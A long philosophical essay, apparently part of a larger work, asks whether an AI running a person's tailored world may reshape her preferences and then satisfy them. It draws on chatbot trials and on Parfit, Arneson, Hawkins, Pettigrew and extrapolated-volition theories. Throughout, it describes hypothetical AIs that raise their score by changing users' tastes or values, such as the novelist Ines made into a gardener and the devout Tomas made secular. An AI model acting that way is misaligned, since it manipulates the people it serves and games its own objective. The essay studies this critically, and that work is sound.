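Companion chatbots allow a more direct test, since researchers can ask people how much they enjoy the AI and how much they want it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked both questions in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by degrees. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences of their own, and expressed interest in the relationship. The cold versions were formal and distant.

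In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were each assigned one version at random and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm AI and come to like the cold one more. But people with the warm AI reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the warmest put people off.

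This is good evidence of preference shift, because participants were randomly assigned an AI and those who got the warm one ended up wanting more of the same kind of thing. Unlike Ines, whose new taste brought her 9 a year, these people came to want something more while enjoying it less. Individually, about 23% of participants fitted that description, although 45% came to both like and want the AI more. An AI that measured success by how often people came back would count the 23% as a success, but one that measured it by how much they enjoyed each visit would not.

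The month of warm conversation had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Talking about personal matters left people slightly worse off emotionally than talking about politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

Another null result is more relevant to tailored worlds. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants an AI that could draw on their earlier conversations. Those participants clearly noticed that it remembered them, but the memory made little difference to most outcomes, including how engaging or likeable they found the AI. In this trial, the AI's friendliness changed people more than its personalisation did. A month of chat history allows very little tailoring, though, and a longer record might have more effect.

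In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or to talk to one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after accounting for their starting levels. But people chose how long to use it, so a bad month could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so it can't show how people would have changed over four weeks without one.

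The two trials' results on personal conversations seem to conflict, but the trials made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations increased people's reliance on the AI compared with conversations about British politics. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence among people who discussed personal topics than among people who chose their own topics, which may well have included their own troubles.

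### From four weeks to fifty years

Ines has spent about 2,600 weeks in her tailored world. The experiment on X lasted seven weeks, and the two chatbot trials lasted four. We can't simply extend their trends that long. In the trial of warm and cold AI, sadness at parting rose by nearly 2 points a week across all versions. At that rate it would reach the top of the scale within about a year, wherever it started, so the rise must slow or stop. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI. Four weeks of data can't show whether the effect would level off at a mild fondness, fade as people got bored, or alter their habits so much that they stopped seeing their friends.

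A change in taste also doesn't make someone a different person. If we count psychological links as Parfit does, someone who starts to want AI company has one new desire, while thousands of memories, beliefs and intentions carry on as before. The experiment on X hints that such change can be uneven. People's views on particular issues moved, but their party allegiance, which is probably closer to how they would describe themselves, did not. Small changes can still add up, as they do when Parfit's surgeon flips more switches.

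To find out whether changes of this sort accumulate, researchers would have to follow people for many years and ask about their projects, their values and the people they love, as well as how much they like the AI. They would also need a similar group without it. Both groups would change a good deal in that time, so researchers could attribute only the difference between them to the AI.

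## Is a person better off if their preferences are changed and then satisfied?

In the ten-year example, Ines's AI scored 78 by turning her into a gardener and would have scored 60 by serving the tastes she already had. Whether Ines gained depends on whether people benefit from satisfying a preference they have only because it was easy to satisfy.

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a case in which changing a person's preferences and then satisfying them does not seem to make the person better off. Parfit injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire would become very painful if you left it unsatisfied for an hour. This never happens, because he supplies you with the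 drug for life. Your days otherwise go on as before.

Parfit calls a theory summative if it gives each satisfied desire a positive number and each frustrated desire a negative one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and adds them up. Suppose he makes you addicted to a drug and supplies it every morning. If satisfying each morning's craving counts for 9 and your frustrated wish to be free of the drug counts for −2 a day, you gain 7 points a day, or about 128,000 over fifty years. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes you better off, and it is hard to disagree, since you would rather he had never given you the craving.

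If the theory were revised to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have, it would imply that great pain can't be bad for anyone. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire for it to stop, but would prefer not to have that desire, since on Parfit's account a state that nobody minded being in would not be painful.

Parfit thinks it is better to count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. He doesn't count the morning cravings separately, because you already took them into account when you formed those preferences.

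Parfit adds a case relevant to very long tailored lives. You could have fifty superb years, or an endless life in which each day is barely worth living and contains a few small pleasures. If each superb year is worth 100 and each year of the endless life is worth 1, the endless life has the higher total after 5,000 years. Parfit expects that he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he led. An AI that added up Ines's small daily satisfactions would choose the endless life for her.

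### When the AI changes the global preferences too

The verdict on the drug depends on Parfit's condition that the person would prefer the same alternative "whichever way his actual life went". The condition holds here because you and the addict you would become agree that addiction is worse. Suppose the injection also made you delighted and proud to be an addict. Then the two of you would disagree about your life as a whole, as the novelist and the gardener do. Global preferences settle a conflict between a craving and a considered view, but in this case you and the addict both hold considered views.

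Parfit gives a small example of such a conflict. He could spend an evening at a party or at home reading *King Lear*, and whichever he chose, he would never regret it. If we counted only the preferences he ends up with, each evening would have been better than the other. So he also considers the preference he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compares how strong the two preferences are. If he would be very glad to have read *Lear* but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, the evening with *Lear* is better for him.

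That is sensible advice about evenings, but an AI could then try to raise Ines's satisfaction with her life as a whole. If ten years of careful gardening neighbours left her ecstatic about her life, and finishing the novel would have left her moderately pleased with it, she is better off with the garden by this standard. Global preferences protect her from changes she would go on regretting, but not from a change thorough enough to remove the regret.

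*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case of changing a person's preferences to satisfy them. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that simulates any experience a person wants, and most people think plugging in would not be good for them. The desire machine leaves the world as it is and changes the person so that they want everything that actually happens. All their desires are then satisfied without any simulation, but they lose any motive to act and slide into lethargy.

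The paper argues that judging such a change by the person's earlier desires would make almost every change a mistake. Judging it by their later desires favours whichever desires are easiest to satisfy. Those are the desires that are already satisfied, so this standard favours putting the person in the machine.

The paper proposes weighting each satisfied desire by how worthwhile its object is. Satisfying a desire for every injustice in the world to happen just as it does would then add little to anyone's well-being. The paper rejects the alternative of allowing only changes that make a person's desires more coherent with one another, because an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's, and because somebody who wants nothing is perfectly coherent.

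This solution gives up the idea that a person's desires alone determine what is good for her, and it requires somebody to judge what is worth wanting. It also does little to resolve Ines's case. Gardening is worth wanting, so the weighting would count against the desire machine but not against turning a novelist into a gardener.

### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a less extreme change in 2006. In his example, he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would instantly replace all these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he knows it would leave him better satisfied over his lifetime. We can also suppose that he is already happy and would hate to lose his present life. Nobody would be deceiving him after he took the pill, because the television and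 the sermons would be real.

If well-being is just how satisfied someone's desires are over a lifetime, Arneson would be better off taking the pill. John Rawls objected to such theories because they treat people as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for a higher total of satisfaction. The pill would suit Arneson if he is such a person, but he may love Sam more than he wants a high total.

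Suppose someone slips the pill into his coffee. That morning, he would consider this one of the worst things that could happen to him. By evening he will be grateful. A critic can argue that his gratitude shouldn't count in favour of the pill. If nobody doses him, the grateful man and his wishes never exist, so nobody's wishes go unsatisfied. Dosing him, however, overrides the wishes of a man who already exists.

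Arneson neglects only wishes that he would have if he took the pill, so his case differs from the usual one of someone misjudging his own interests. A teenager who ruins his hearing, for example, neglects the wishes of an adult he will become anyway.

Many people would say instead that the pill would be good for him but that nobody may force it on him. That rule explains why we shouldn't slip it into his coffee, but not why his friends would be upset if he swallowed it by accident, since nobody would have forced it on him. Arneson thought the friends should be neither glad nor sad for the man's sake, because his desires before and after the pill are too different to compare. If Arneson is right, they also have no reason, for the man's sake, to warn him that the sweet in his hand is the pill.

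The argument against forcing the pill on him relies on the idea that we should treat people as they want to be treated, but it is hard to say which of their wishes this means. If it means their wishes at the time we act, we should ignore changes that we know are coming, and a parent shouldn't buy school shoes with room to grow. If it means the wishes they will have if we do nothing, the accident becomes a problem again, because the man with the sweet will soon be content watching television and his wishes would give us no reason to stop him.

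### Preference-affecting views

A preference-affecting view is an attempt to turn this argument into a theory. On this view, satisfying someone's preferences is good for them, but giving them new preferences and satisfying those is neutral. It is modelled on a slogan from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Versions of the view differ over whether to count only preferences that exist now, only those that will exist whatever we do, or also new preferences when they are frustrated.

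On any of these versions, the pleasure Ines will take in her garden doesn't justify making her want one. But the view has unwelcome implications, and some of them extend beyond the tailored world. People who don't exist yet have no preferences, so creating them and making them happy is neutral too. Human extinction would still be bad for everyone it killed, but the loss of all the happy lives that might have followed would not make it worse.

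The theory also seems to miss something in cases like Ines's. People often do well to acquire interests they never asked for, yet on this theory every such gain is neutral. A defender can reply that children already want company and dislike being bored, and that a new interest helps satisfy those wants. Sometimes a new interest also brings out a liking that a person had all along. Perhaps Ines would always have loved gardening if she had tried it. The defender has to limit this reply, though, because an AI could say the same about nearly any taste it managed to produce.

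Dale Dorsey defends a related view about prudence, meaning what it makes sense for people to choose for their own sake. In his example, Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests. She could instead take a pill that makes her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey grants that she would be equally well off either way, but thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. He argues that a desire can't be a reason for an act if a person will have that desire only because of the act.

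Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, answers with two cases:

- Steven is depressed and will live out his days in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. Either of two drugs would cure him. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. At present he doesn't care about the weather at all.
- Riesen must paint his house white or grey. He now prefers white, but if he thought about it for longer he would come to prefer grey. He would be happy with either colour for ever.

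Steven should obviously take Drug C, yet his only reason to take it is a desire the drug would give him. Riesen would be making no mistake if he went on thinking. Heathwood concludes that changing one's desires to fit the world is just as prudent as changing the world to fit one's desires. He suspects that people judge Faith harshly because they dislike mind-altering pills, because her ambition is long-standing, and because being an astronaut seems the greater achievement.

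Steven's case is a counterexample to a rule that ignores every desire the choice creates, but not to a preference-affecting view that ignores new satisfied desires and counts new frustrated ones. On that view, Drug C scores zero and Drug W scores less than zero, because Drug W would leave Steven longing for sunshine in Fargo. But a new desire can then only lower a person's score, and no life satisfies every desire, so an AI that applied the view strictly would avoid introducing Ines to anything.

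Neither case is much like Ines's. Steven has no earlier preference to lose, and Riesen changes his mind only about paint. Ines's wish to write supports her plans, her friendships and much of her self-respect. Heathwood has shown that a created desire can give someone a reason, but it doesn't follow that created desires can replace all the old ones without the person losing anything.

One compromise is to count new preferences only if the gain from them passes a threshold. If the threshold were 20 points, an AI planning ten years ahead would leave Ines alone, because she would gain only 18 from the garden in that time. Over fifty years she would gain 138, so a fixed threshold only delays the change until the AI plans further ahead.

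### Hawkins on radical change

In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Hawkins (2019) starts from a different account of well-being. She calls a change radical if several of a person's core values change, or if a deeper feature of their psychology does, such as how extraverted they are. Radical change comes in degrees. Ines's change over fifty years would easily count as radical, since she has lost her impatience and no longer cares about fiction.

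In Hawkins's framework, what is good for someone at a given time depends on the person and the world at that time, not on what they wanted earlier. This excludes desire-satisfaction theories, including those that appeal to what a fully informed person would want, but is compatible with hedonism and objective-list theories. On this view, people have most reason, for their own sake, to choose whichever future contains the most well-being.

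Hawkins tests the framework on two women. Sharon, a painter with recurrent major depression, has come to see her illness as the mark of a deep and creative person, and refuses medication that would end it. Hawkins stipulates that the drug would, as Sharon fears, alter her personality and make her give up painting. But Sharon would also find equally absorbing work, keep the loving relationships that her depression now ruins, and look back on taking the drug as an excellent decision. Hawkins thinks the change would be good for Sharon, even though Sharon does not want it now.

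In one thought experiment, a scientist offers Chloe, whose life is going fairly well, a "magnificent alteration" that would erase her memories, beliefs and values and give her a new personality designed for success. He has evidence that she would be much better off. Chloe is appalled, and most readers will side with her. The framework seems to support the alteration as well as the medication, so Hawkins looks for a difference between the two.

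Hawkins first considers numerical identity, or whether the altered woman would still be Chloe. Bernard Williams asked whether you should dread torture if your captors would first erase your mind and fill it with someone else's memories. It seems that you should. Hawkins concludes that people can survive even that, so on her view Chloe would still exist after the alteration. Those who think we are essentially persons, with certain psychological connections, will disagree.

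According to theories of narrative identity, which Hawkins discusses as character identity, Chloe would become a new self. But these theories don't specify how much someone can change and remain the same self, and some would probably imply that Sharon becomes a new self too. After a few years on medication, she would care little about most of what had mattered to her, and she might have to admit that she had never been as deep as she thought. A theory that counted both changes as bad would not explain why one of them is good.

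Hawkins finds a better explanation in transition costs. A person who changes radically may lose her friends, her career and her pastimes, and she needs time to replace them. The new life has to be good enough to make up for those lean years and still beat every less drastic option. Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. If Ines's present life is worth 6 a year, and a changed life would be worth 9 a year after *c* years of rebuilding worth nothing, the change pays over *n* years only if

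9(*n* − *c*) > 6*n*, or *n* > 3*c*.

If rebuilding takes ten years, she needs more than thirty to come out ahead.

The explanation works well for ordinary lives but much less well for tailored ones. An AI could supply congenial company and absorbing work within a year, in which case Ines would break even soon after the third year. It could also change her so gradually that she had no lean years. Hawkins says that starting over makes most sense for the very young, because they have time to build a new life. In a world where people live for centuries, everyone would have that time.

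Some goods still can't be replaced quickly. Hawkins suggests that a relationship may be worth more when the feelings are strong and mutual, and when it lasts a long time. Replacing a forty-year bond would take forty years, and Ines's simulated friends can't return her feelings if they have none. On this view, her greatest loss may be her sister, however well the garden suits her.

The scientist might also object that Hawkins hasn't answered him, because he claimed that Chloe would be much better off overall, even counting the transition. Hawkins replies that this is logically possible but would be rare, for instance if Chloe's life had been miserable. If it did happen, her framework would imply that the alteration should go ahead.

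Hawkins admits that she hasn't solved the whole problem. She tentatively concludes that staying the same has no value in itself for a person, and that identity matters because some of the best things in a person's life require her to be who she is. If that is right, an AI that kept Ines's character intact but let her lose everything that depended on it would have preserved very little of value to her.

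### Letting every self have a say

All the views so far favour one stage of a person's life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how to choose when one's values change over time. One of his characters, Aneri, can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work suits her current values, while police work would frustrate her now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplaces, and after some years in the police she would value conformity more. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her today.

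In 2006, Krister Bykvist endorsed comparing how much each possible future self wants its own life. As *The Desire Machine* summarises it, if one wants its life more than another wants its own, the first life is better for you. Pettigrew would instead take a weighted average of the values of Aneri's past, present and future selves, and combine it with her present beliefs about what will happen. The following example uses invented scores out of 100, assumes that Aneri is certain of the outcomes, and leaves out her past selves for simplicity.

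| How we score the two careers | Conservation | Police |
|---|---|---|
| By her present values | 70 | 25 |
| By the values she would come to have in that job | 70 | 75 |
| Bykvist's principle | 70 | 75 |
| Pettigrew's average, half the weight on her present self | 70 | 50 |
| Pettigrew's average, 5% of the weight on her present self | 70 | 72.5 |

On Bykvist's principle, Aneri should join the police. Pettigrew's average gives police work 75 − 50*w*, where *w* is the weight on her present self. That beats conservation only if *w* is below a tenth, so the two methods disagree unless her present self gets almost no weight. The scores also need a common scale, as Ines's 6 and 9 did. If police training merely made Aneri mark everything six points more generously, her true score for the job would be 69, and she should choose conservation on Bykvist's principle.

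Pettigrew thinks of himself as a kind of corporate body made up of all his selves, so much depends on how many votes each self gets. Suppose Ines gets one vote for each adult year: ten before she entered her tailored world, two in the garden before her tastes changed, and forty-eight as a gardener. Her selves from the first twelve years rate life in the garden at 3 and the later ones rate it at 9, for an average of 7.8, compared with 6 for a life at the desk. If an AI plans for five centuries, it creates so many gardener selves that the novelist's ratings barely affect the average.

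If a vote instead lost a tenth of its weight with each year of distance from the moment of choice, the garden would score about 6.05 and the desk 6, almost a tie. This resembles Parfit's suggestion that special concern can fade as connections do. The result depends on how fast votes fade, and Ines's preferences give no basis for choosing that rate.

Pettigrew's example of Blandine shows a problem with giving past selves votes. She wanted for years to be a musician, but she lost that desire completely and now wants to study physics. When friends invite her to join a band, her past selves would vote for it, and letting them win seems unfair to her. But if past selves have no votes, an AI can deprive the novelist of her vote by waiting until she has become a past self.

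Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a problem somewhat like Ines's. If she writes the novel she has been planning for five years, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. An AI that aimed at her later satisfaction could easily achieve it by making sure she writes the book but learns nothing from it.

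Pettigrew has also applied his average to nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it by their own values. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein noticed that this test is unreliable when the nudge changes a person's values, because she may approve only because they changed. Pettigrew's average is harder to sway because it also counts the values of her earlier selves. A nudge can still tip the average in its favour if its effects last long enough.

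### Adapting to illness, age and parenthood

Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people form them because they can't have what they used to want. Critics distrust such preferences as a guide to well-being. The orphan monk of the first section wants only the life he has always known. If satisfied preferences are all that matters, deprivation does little harm once it has lasted long enough for people to stop minding. On that view, Ines's AI needn't find her any real readers if she stops wanting them.

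Yet people adapt all the time, and they are often better off for it. Children stop wanting to be astronauts, and older people give up ambitions that suited them at thirty. Pettigrew notes that a chronic or terminal diagnosis can change what a patient values. He also watched some of his friends come to value time with their children above time with him and their other friends. It would be odd to call all these people's contentment worthless because they didn't want such a life beforehand.

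Suppose a woman loves running and rates her life at 8, but then an illness leaves her unable to run. If she kept longing to run, she would rate her life at 2. Instead, she takes up swimming, comes to love it, and rates her life at 7. Given the illness, adapting has clearly made her better off, and we would miss this if we judged her well-being only by her old preferences. If Heathwood is right, her enjoyment of swimming is worth as much as an equal enjoyment of running.

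But her rating of 7 doesn't show that the illness made her life only one point worse. Crippling a healthy runner wouldn't be a favour to her, even if she would probably be happier as a swimmer and rate her life at 9. People adapt to make the best of what they can still do. Ines could still write when the gardener moved in next door, so she had no loss to adapt to.

Parenthood is a harder comparison, because it too is often a choice between two good lives, and the parents' new values help to make the chosen one good. But when Pettigrew's friends became parents, they didn't like their friends any less. Their new attachment mattered more to them than the old ones but didn't replace them. Ines took up gardening and lost her interest in fiction and in her sister. If she had kept writing and ringing her sister, it would be much easier to believe that gardening had been good for her.

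## Could the AI serve what the person would want if better informed?

An AI that follows the preferences Ines has as a novelist keeps her at her desk, while one that follows the preferences she would have as a gardener has a motive to turn her into one. The AI could instead follow the preferences Ines would have if she knew enough. If it worked these out from Ines as she was when she arrived, it couldn't raise its score by making her easier to please.

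### From wants to informed wants

A person's wants are a poor guide when she has the facts wrong. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, give the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water. Full-information theories of well-being hold that what is good for someone is what she would want if she were fully informed about her options and reasoned without mistakes. These theories also cover things she has never thought of wanting. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel imagines that he has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it, so eating some would be good for him.

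The simplest version of the theory goes wrong because a fully informed person has different needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's desire for a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer. To avoid this kind of problem, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that the informed self act as an adviser, who considers the actual person's situation and decides what it would want that person to want.

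Yampolskiy's universes would follow Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which is closely related to Railton's theory. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knows and knew themselves perfectly. Muehlhauser and Williamson, who examine the version for one person, point out that Railton was defining a person's good, so his theory has to give a plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky wanted a way for an AI to find out what is good for people, which can be useful even if it sometimes errs.

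The difference matters for a challenge from the philosopher David Enoch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made the time what it is, a flat battery couldn't make the reading wrong. Enoch asks why someone who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good for us should then prefer informed wants to actual ones. Sobel answers that information lets people respond to what an option is really like, just as cleansing the palate between flavours makes an ice-cream tasting fair without assuming which flavour should win. Enoch's point about the watch is no objection to an AI that uses extrapolation only as a method, but then something other than the method must determine what is good for Ines. Muehlhauser and Williamson don't say what that is.

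### What the AI would do

A long comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently by Yudkowsky himself, outlines how an AI might go about this. With Railton's adviser added, the procedure is as follows:

1. The AI observes the person and builds a model that predicts her decisions.
2. It separates what the model values from what the model believes.
3. It replaces the model's beliefs with its own better ones and runs the model again. The model now refuses the bleach and asks for water.
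4. It lets the model reason for longer, with accurate knowledge of itself and perhaps some freedom to change itself.
5. It gives the resulting adviser an accurate description of the actual person, and reads off what the adviser wants for her.

The second and fourth steps are harder than they look. According to the comment, people typically feel losses 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, and experimenters can get them to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make such a person consistent, the AI has to discard at least one of these preferences. Better information about the options may not show which one, so the AI may have to decide what she values in order to correct her reasoning.

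A more serious difficulty arises if the adviser turns out very different from the person. Suppose Tomas, a devout Catholic of fifty, has a tailored world of his own. He prays every morning, keeps Lent strictly, and no longer speaks to a brother who mocks religion. His AI runs the procedure, and the informed Tomas turns out to be secular. This could happen in two ways:

- **The forged records.** Tomas's faith rests on a healing at a shrine, and the AI knows that someone forged the medical records.
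- **The sampled lives.** The AI has no fact that would count against his faith, but the model has experienced many secular lives and come to prefer them.

If the AI gave Tomas whatever his informed self wanted for itself, it would in either case close his church and free up his Sundays. Tomas would hate this, and the informed self who would have liked it exists only in the model.

### Can one adviser know every life?

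Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. His main argument runs like this:

1. The adviser must know what each life open to the person would be like.
2. It can know some of those lives only by living them.
3. Living one life can leave it unable to experience another without bias.
4. So it can't simply live them in turn, because the earlier lives would affect how it experienced the later ones.
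5. It could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, so the adviser may still misjudge what that life was worth.
6. So no single viewpoint can hold the first-hand knowledge that the theory requires.

Tomas trusts that God will look after him. An adviser who also remembers a thousand secular lives may recall that he felt this trust but be unable to feel it again, and may find the memory embarrassing. If the adviser ended up devout, he might remember the secular lives as years of exile. In both cases he would judge some of the lives from outside.

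Sobel also worried that the repeated amnesia might drive the adviser insane. Or, having known near-perfect lives, the adviser might think its ordinary counterpart better off dead, much as people might feel about their own lives after a severe brain injury. The comment apparently by Yudkowsky attributes the second worry to the human habit of measuring losses from one's present position, which a consistent adviser would have given up. Another commenter thinks the adviser would instead recommend raising the person to its own level. That is kinder, but Tomas might keep very little of his narrative identity if he were raised to the level of his secular adviser.

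The writer Gwern, who reviews the debate in *Against utilitarianism*, replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes. He cites Stephen Campbell, who accepts a roughly accurate ranking of lives because we already make do with rough rankings of ice-cream flavours. This is a good defence of an AI, which doesn't need a perfect ranking to keep people away from bleach. It is less reassuring about Tomas, because mistakes are most likely where two lives differ most, and a devout life differs greatly from a secular one.

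The second step is also open to doubt. Someone addicted to heroin knows addiction first-hand and may think heroin is wonderful, but the comment's author doesn't want his extrapolated self to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather it judged future experiences by his current values. If the AI did this for Tomas, it would judge the sampled lives by his Catholic values and probably wouldn't recommend them.

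### Why the advice might not bind him

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that even a coherent adviser might have no authority over the person it advises. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, sets out two arguments.

The first starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. The adviser may need emotional capacities she lacks to understand every life open to her, and those capacities can give it concerns she doesn't share. She may then not care about what it wants for her. For example, a woman who freely points out her friends' faults may be insensitive to the discomfort she causes. Her adviser has to be sensitive to it to understand her options, and may therefore want her to be gentler. But she may care no more about this advice than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order.

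Rosati's second argument is that the adviser can't exist. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, unlike choosing peach ice cream over liquorice, means developing or stifling certain sensibilities. Ordinarily, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who fully appreciated both would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine.

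Her contrast is still useful because it shows that Ines's garden is not much like Sobel's pineapple. Tasting pineapple would show Sobel something about the tastes he already has, whereas Ines gained new tastes and lost some of her old ones over ten years beside the charming gardener. An AI that predicts she would want a garden if she knew more about gardening may be predicting that she would want one if she were someone else.

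This objection is about narrative identity, or whether the adviser has kept enough of Tomas's values to speak for him. The adviser is plainly not numerically the same as Tomas, since it is a model running on a computer, but people often take advice from others. Shemmer reports that Rosati allows an informed self to have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that it addresses the concerns that made us want a wider view. The adviser who has learned of the forged records passes this test, since Tomas presumably cares whether the healing happened, but the adviser who has merely come to enjoy secular lives doesn't obviously pass it.

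Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are part of her motivation, even when they conflict with her other motives, so a full-information theory can take them into account. But Tomas's ideal is to be holier, and he would be an unbeliever if he knew more. The AI could therefore work out what he would want as the saint he wishes to be, or as the unbeliever he would become with more knowledge. Extrapolated volition includes both conditions, with no rule for which takes priority.

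### Paul on choices that change the chooser

Suppose the AI skips the adviser and correctly tells Tomas that he rates his present life at 7 and would rate a secular one at 8 once he had settled into it. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) gives a reason this might not help him. Some experiences teach us what we couldn't have learned in any other way, and some also change what we care about. Becoming a parent can do both. Before having a child, a person can't know what it will be like for her, however many parents she asks, and afterwards she will judge it by values she didn't have when she chose.

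The AI knows far more than other parents do, but it faces the same difficulty. The 8 reflects the values of a man who has stopped believing. Tomas can believe the forecast without knowing what that man finds so good about his life, and he would have to adopt the man's values to share his assessment. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) lists becoming someone you now find morally objectionable among the risks of such choices. If Tomas thinks that abandoning God is a grave wrong, being told that he will be happy afterwards may make the prospect worse.

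Several philosophers reply to Paul that people can often rank their options by what they know in advance. She answers that the unknown part can outweigh everything they know. In *Rational transformative decision-making*, Villiger (2021) uses what people have learned from earlier decisions of this kind to try to limit that danger when they want the transformation. That could help someone who longs for a child, but not Tomas, who doesn't want to lose his faith.

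The forecast can still be useful despite Paul's argument. If the AI predicted that Tomas would rate a secular life at 1, he would have another good reason to avoid it. But a forecast of 8 doesn't show that he ought to want that life.

### Keeping the adviser answerable

Railton replies to the worry about differences between the adviser and the actual person that the adviser need only say what it wants for that person. A secular adviser could see that Tomas gets peace and company from his parish, and want him to stay. Shemmer objects that Railton hasn't said how the adviser should adapt its own wants to someone else's life. If we tell it to be benevolent, we are telling it to promote Tomas's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define.

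Shemmer's solution is to allow only advice that Tomas could reasonably accept. He or someone he has good reason to trust must be able to see the justification, which must start from his own goals and rely on information that people can check. By this standard, the AI should tell him about the forged records, because he cares whether the healing was real and an expert he trusts could examine them. It should not recommend a secular life merely because the model enjoyed several, since nobody can check that enjoyment and it serves none of his goals.

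This standard protects Tomas, but it can also rule out changes that might make a person better off. Shemmer imagines a homophobe whose informed self came to respect gay people after being stranded on an island with a gay man for two weeks. The informed self thinks prejudice is keeping the homophobe from happiness, and most readers will agree. But the homophobe could only conclude that his other self had been bewitched or had gone mad, so the standard doesn't allow the adviser to recommend the change. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or some of our intuitions about well-being.

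Another approach is to limit the idealisation itself. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean what a person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such a theory. Yudkowsky's definition gives people some say, since it refers to their volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI could therefore ask Tomas about each step before taking it. He might agree to let the model study the history of the gospels and the best arguments against God, but refuse to let it spend six months living as an unbeliever. In the sampled-lives case, the informed Tomas would then still be devout, and the AI would leave his faith alone.

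The result depends on whom the AI asks. The original Tomas vetoes the six months. But the latest version of the model has already absorbed the arguments against God, so it may be curious enough to agree, and even more curious about the next step. Asking the original produces a Catholic, while asking the latest version each time may produce an atheist, even though a model of Tomas approved every step. Letting the original decide also has a drawback. He might refuse to let anyone look into the shrine, just as he might reach for the glass of bleach and refuse to hear what is in it. The AI would then have to keep serving a belief that rests on a forgery.

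A third approach, which Muehlhauser and Williamson adapt from a suggestion by Bostrom, uses several advisers. The AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and appoints some of them to a parliament where they vote and make trades. No version has to live more than one life, so Sobel's problem with amnesia doesn't arise. The parliament also deals with another of his objections, that an adviser extrapolated from Tomas today may disagree with one extrapolated from him next year. But no member can compare its own life with all the others at first hand, and the advisers might still think ordinary people better off dead.

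Some invented numbers can illustrate what a parliament might recommend in the case of the sampled lives. The parliament must settle whether Tomas stays in the Church and whether he invites his brother back. For each question, the AI picks one member at random to decide, but the members may bargain first.

| Members | On the Church | Worth to them | On the brother | Worth to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
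| Secular | Tomas leaves | 3 | Tomas invites him back | 8 |
| Devout | Tomas stays | 10 | Tomas keeps him away | 2 |

If 60 of the 100 members are secular, they have a 60% chance of getting their way on each question and can expect 0.6 × (3 + 8) = 6.6 points. The devout members can expect 0.4 × (10 + 2) = 4.8. Both groups do better if they agree that Tomas stays in the Church and invites his brother back, which gives the secular members 8 and the devout members 10. Each group compares only its own scores, so the bargain doesn't require a common scale, as averaging a person's earlier and later values would.

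But if 80 of the members are secular, they can expect 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 points without a deal, so they turn down the bargain, and Tomas has an 80% chance of being advised to leave the Church. Muehlhauser and Williamson warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive him insane, picking members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Tomas's possible selves may all be sane, but the AI still has to decide how many secular ones to include.

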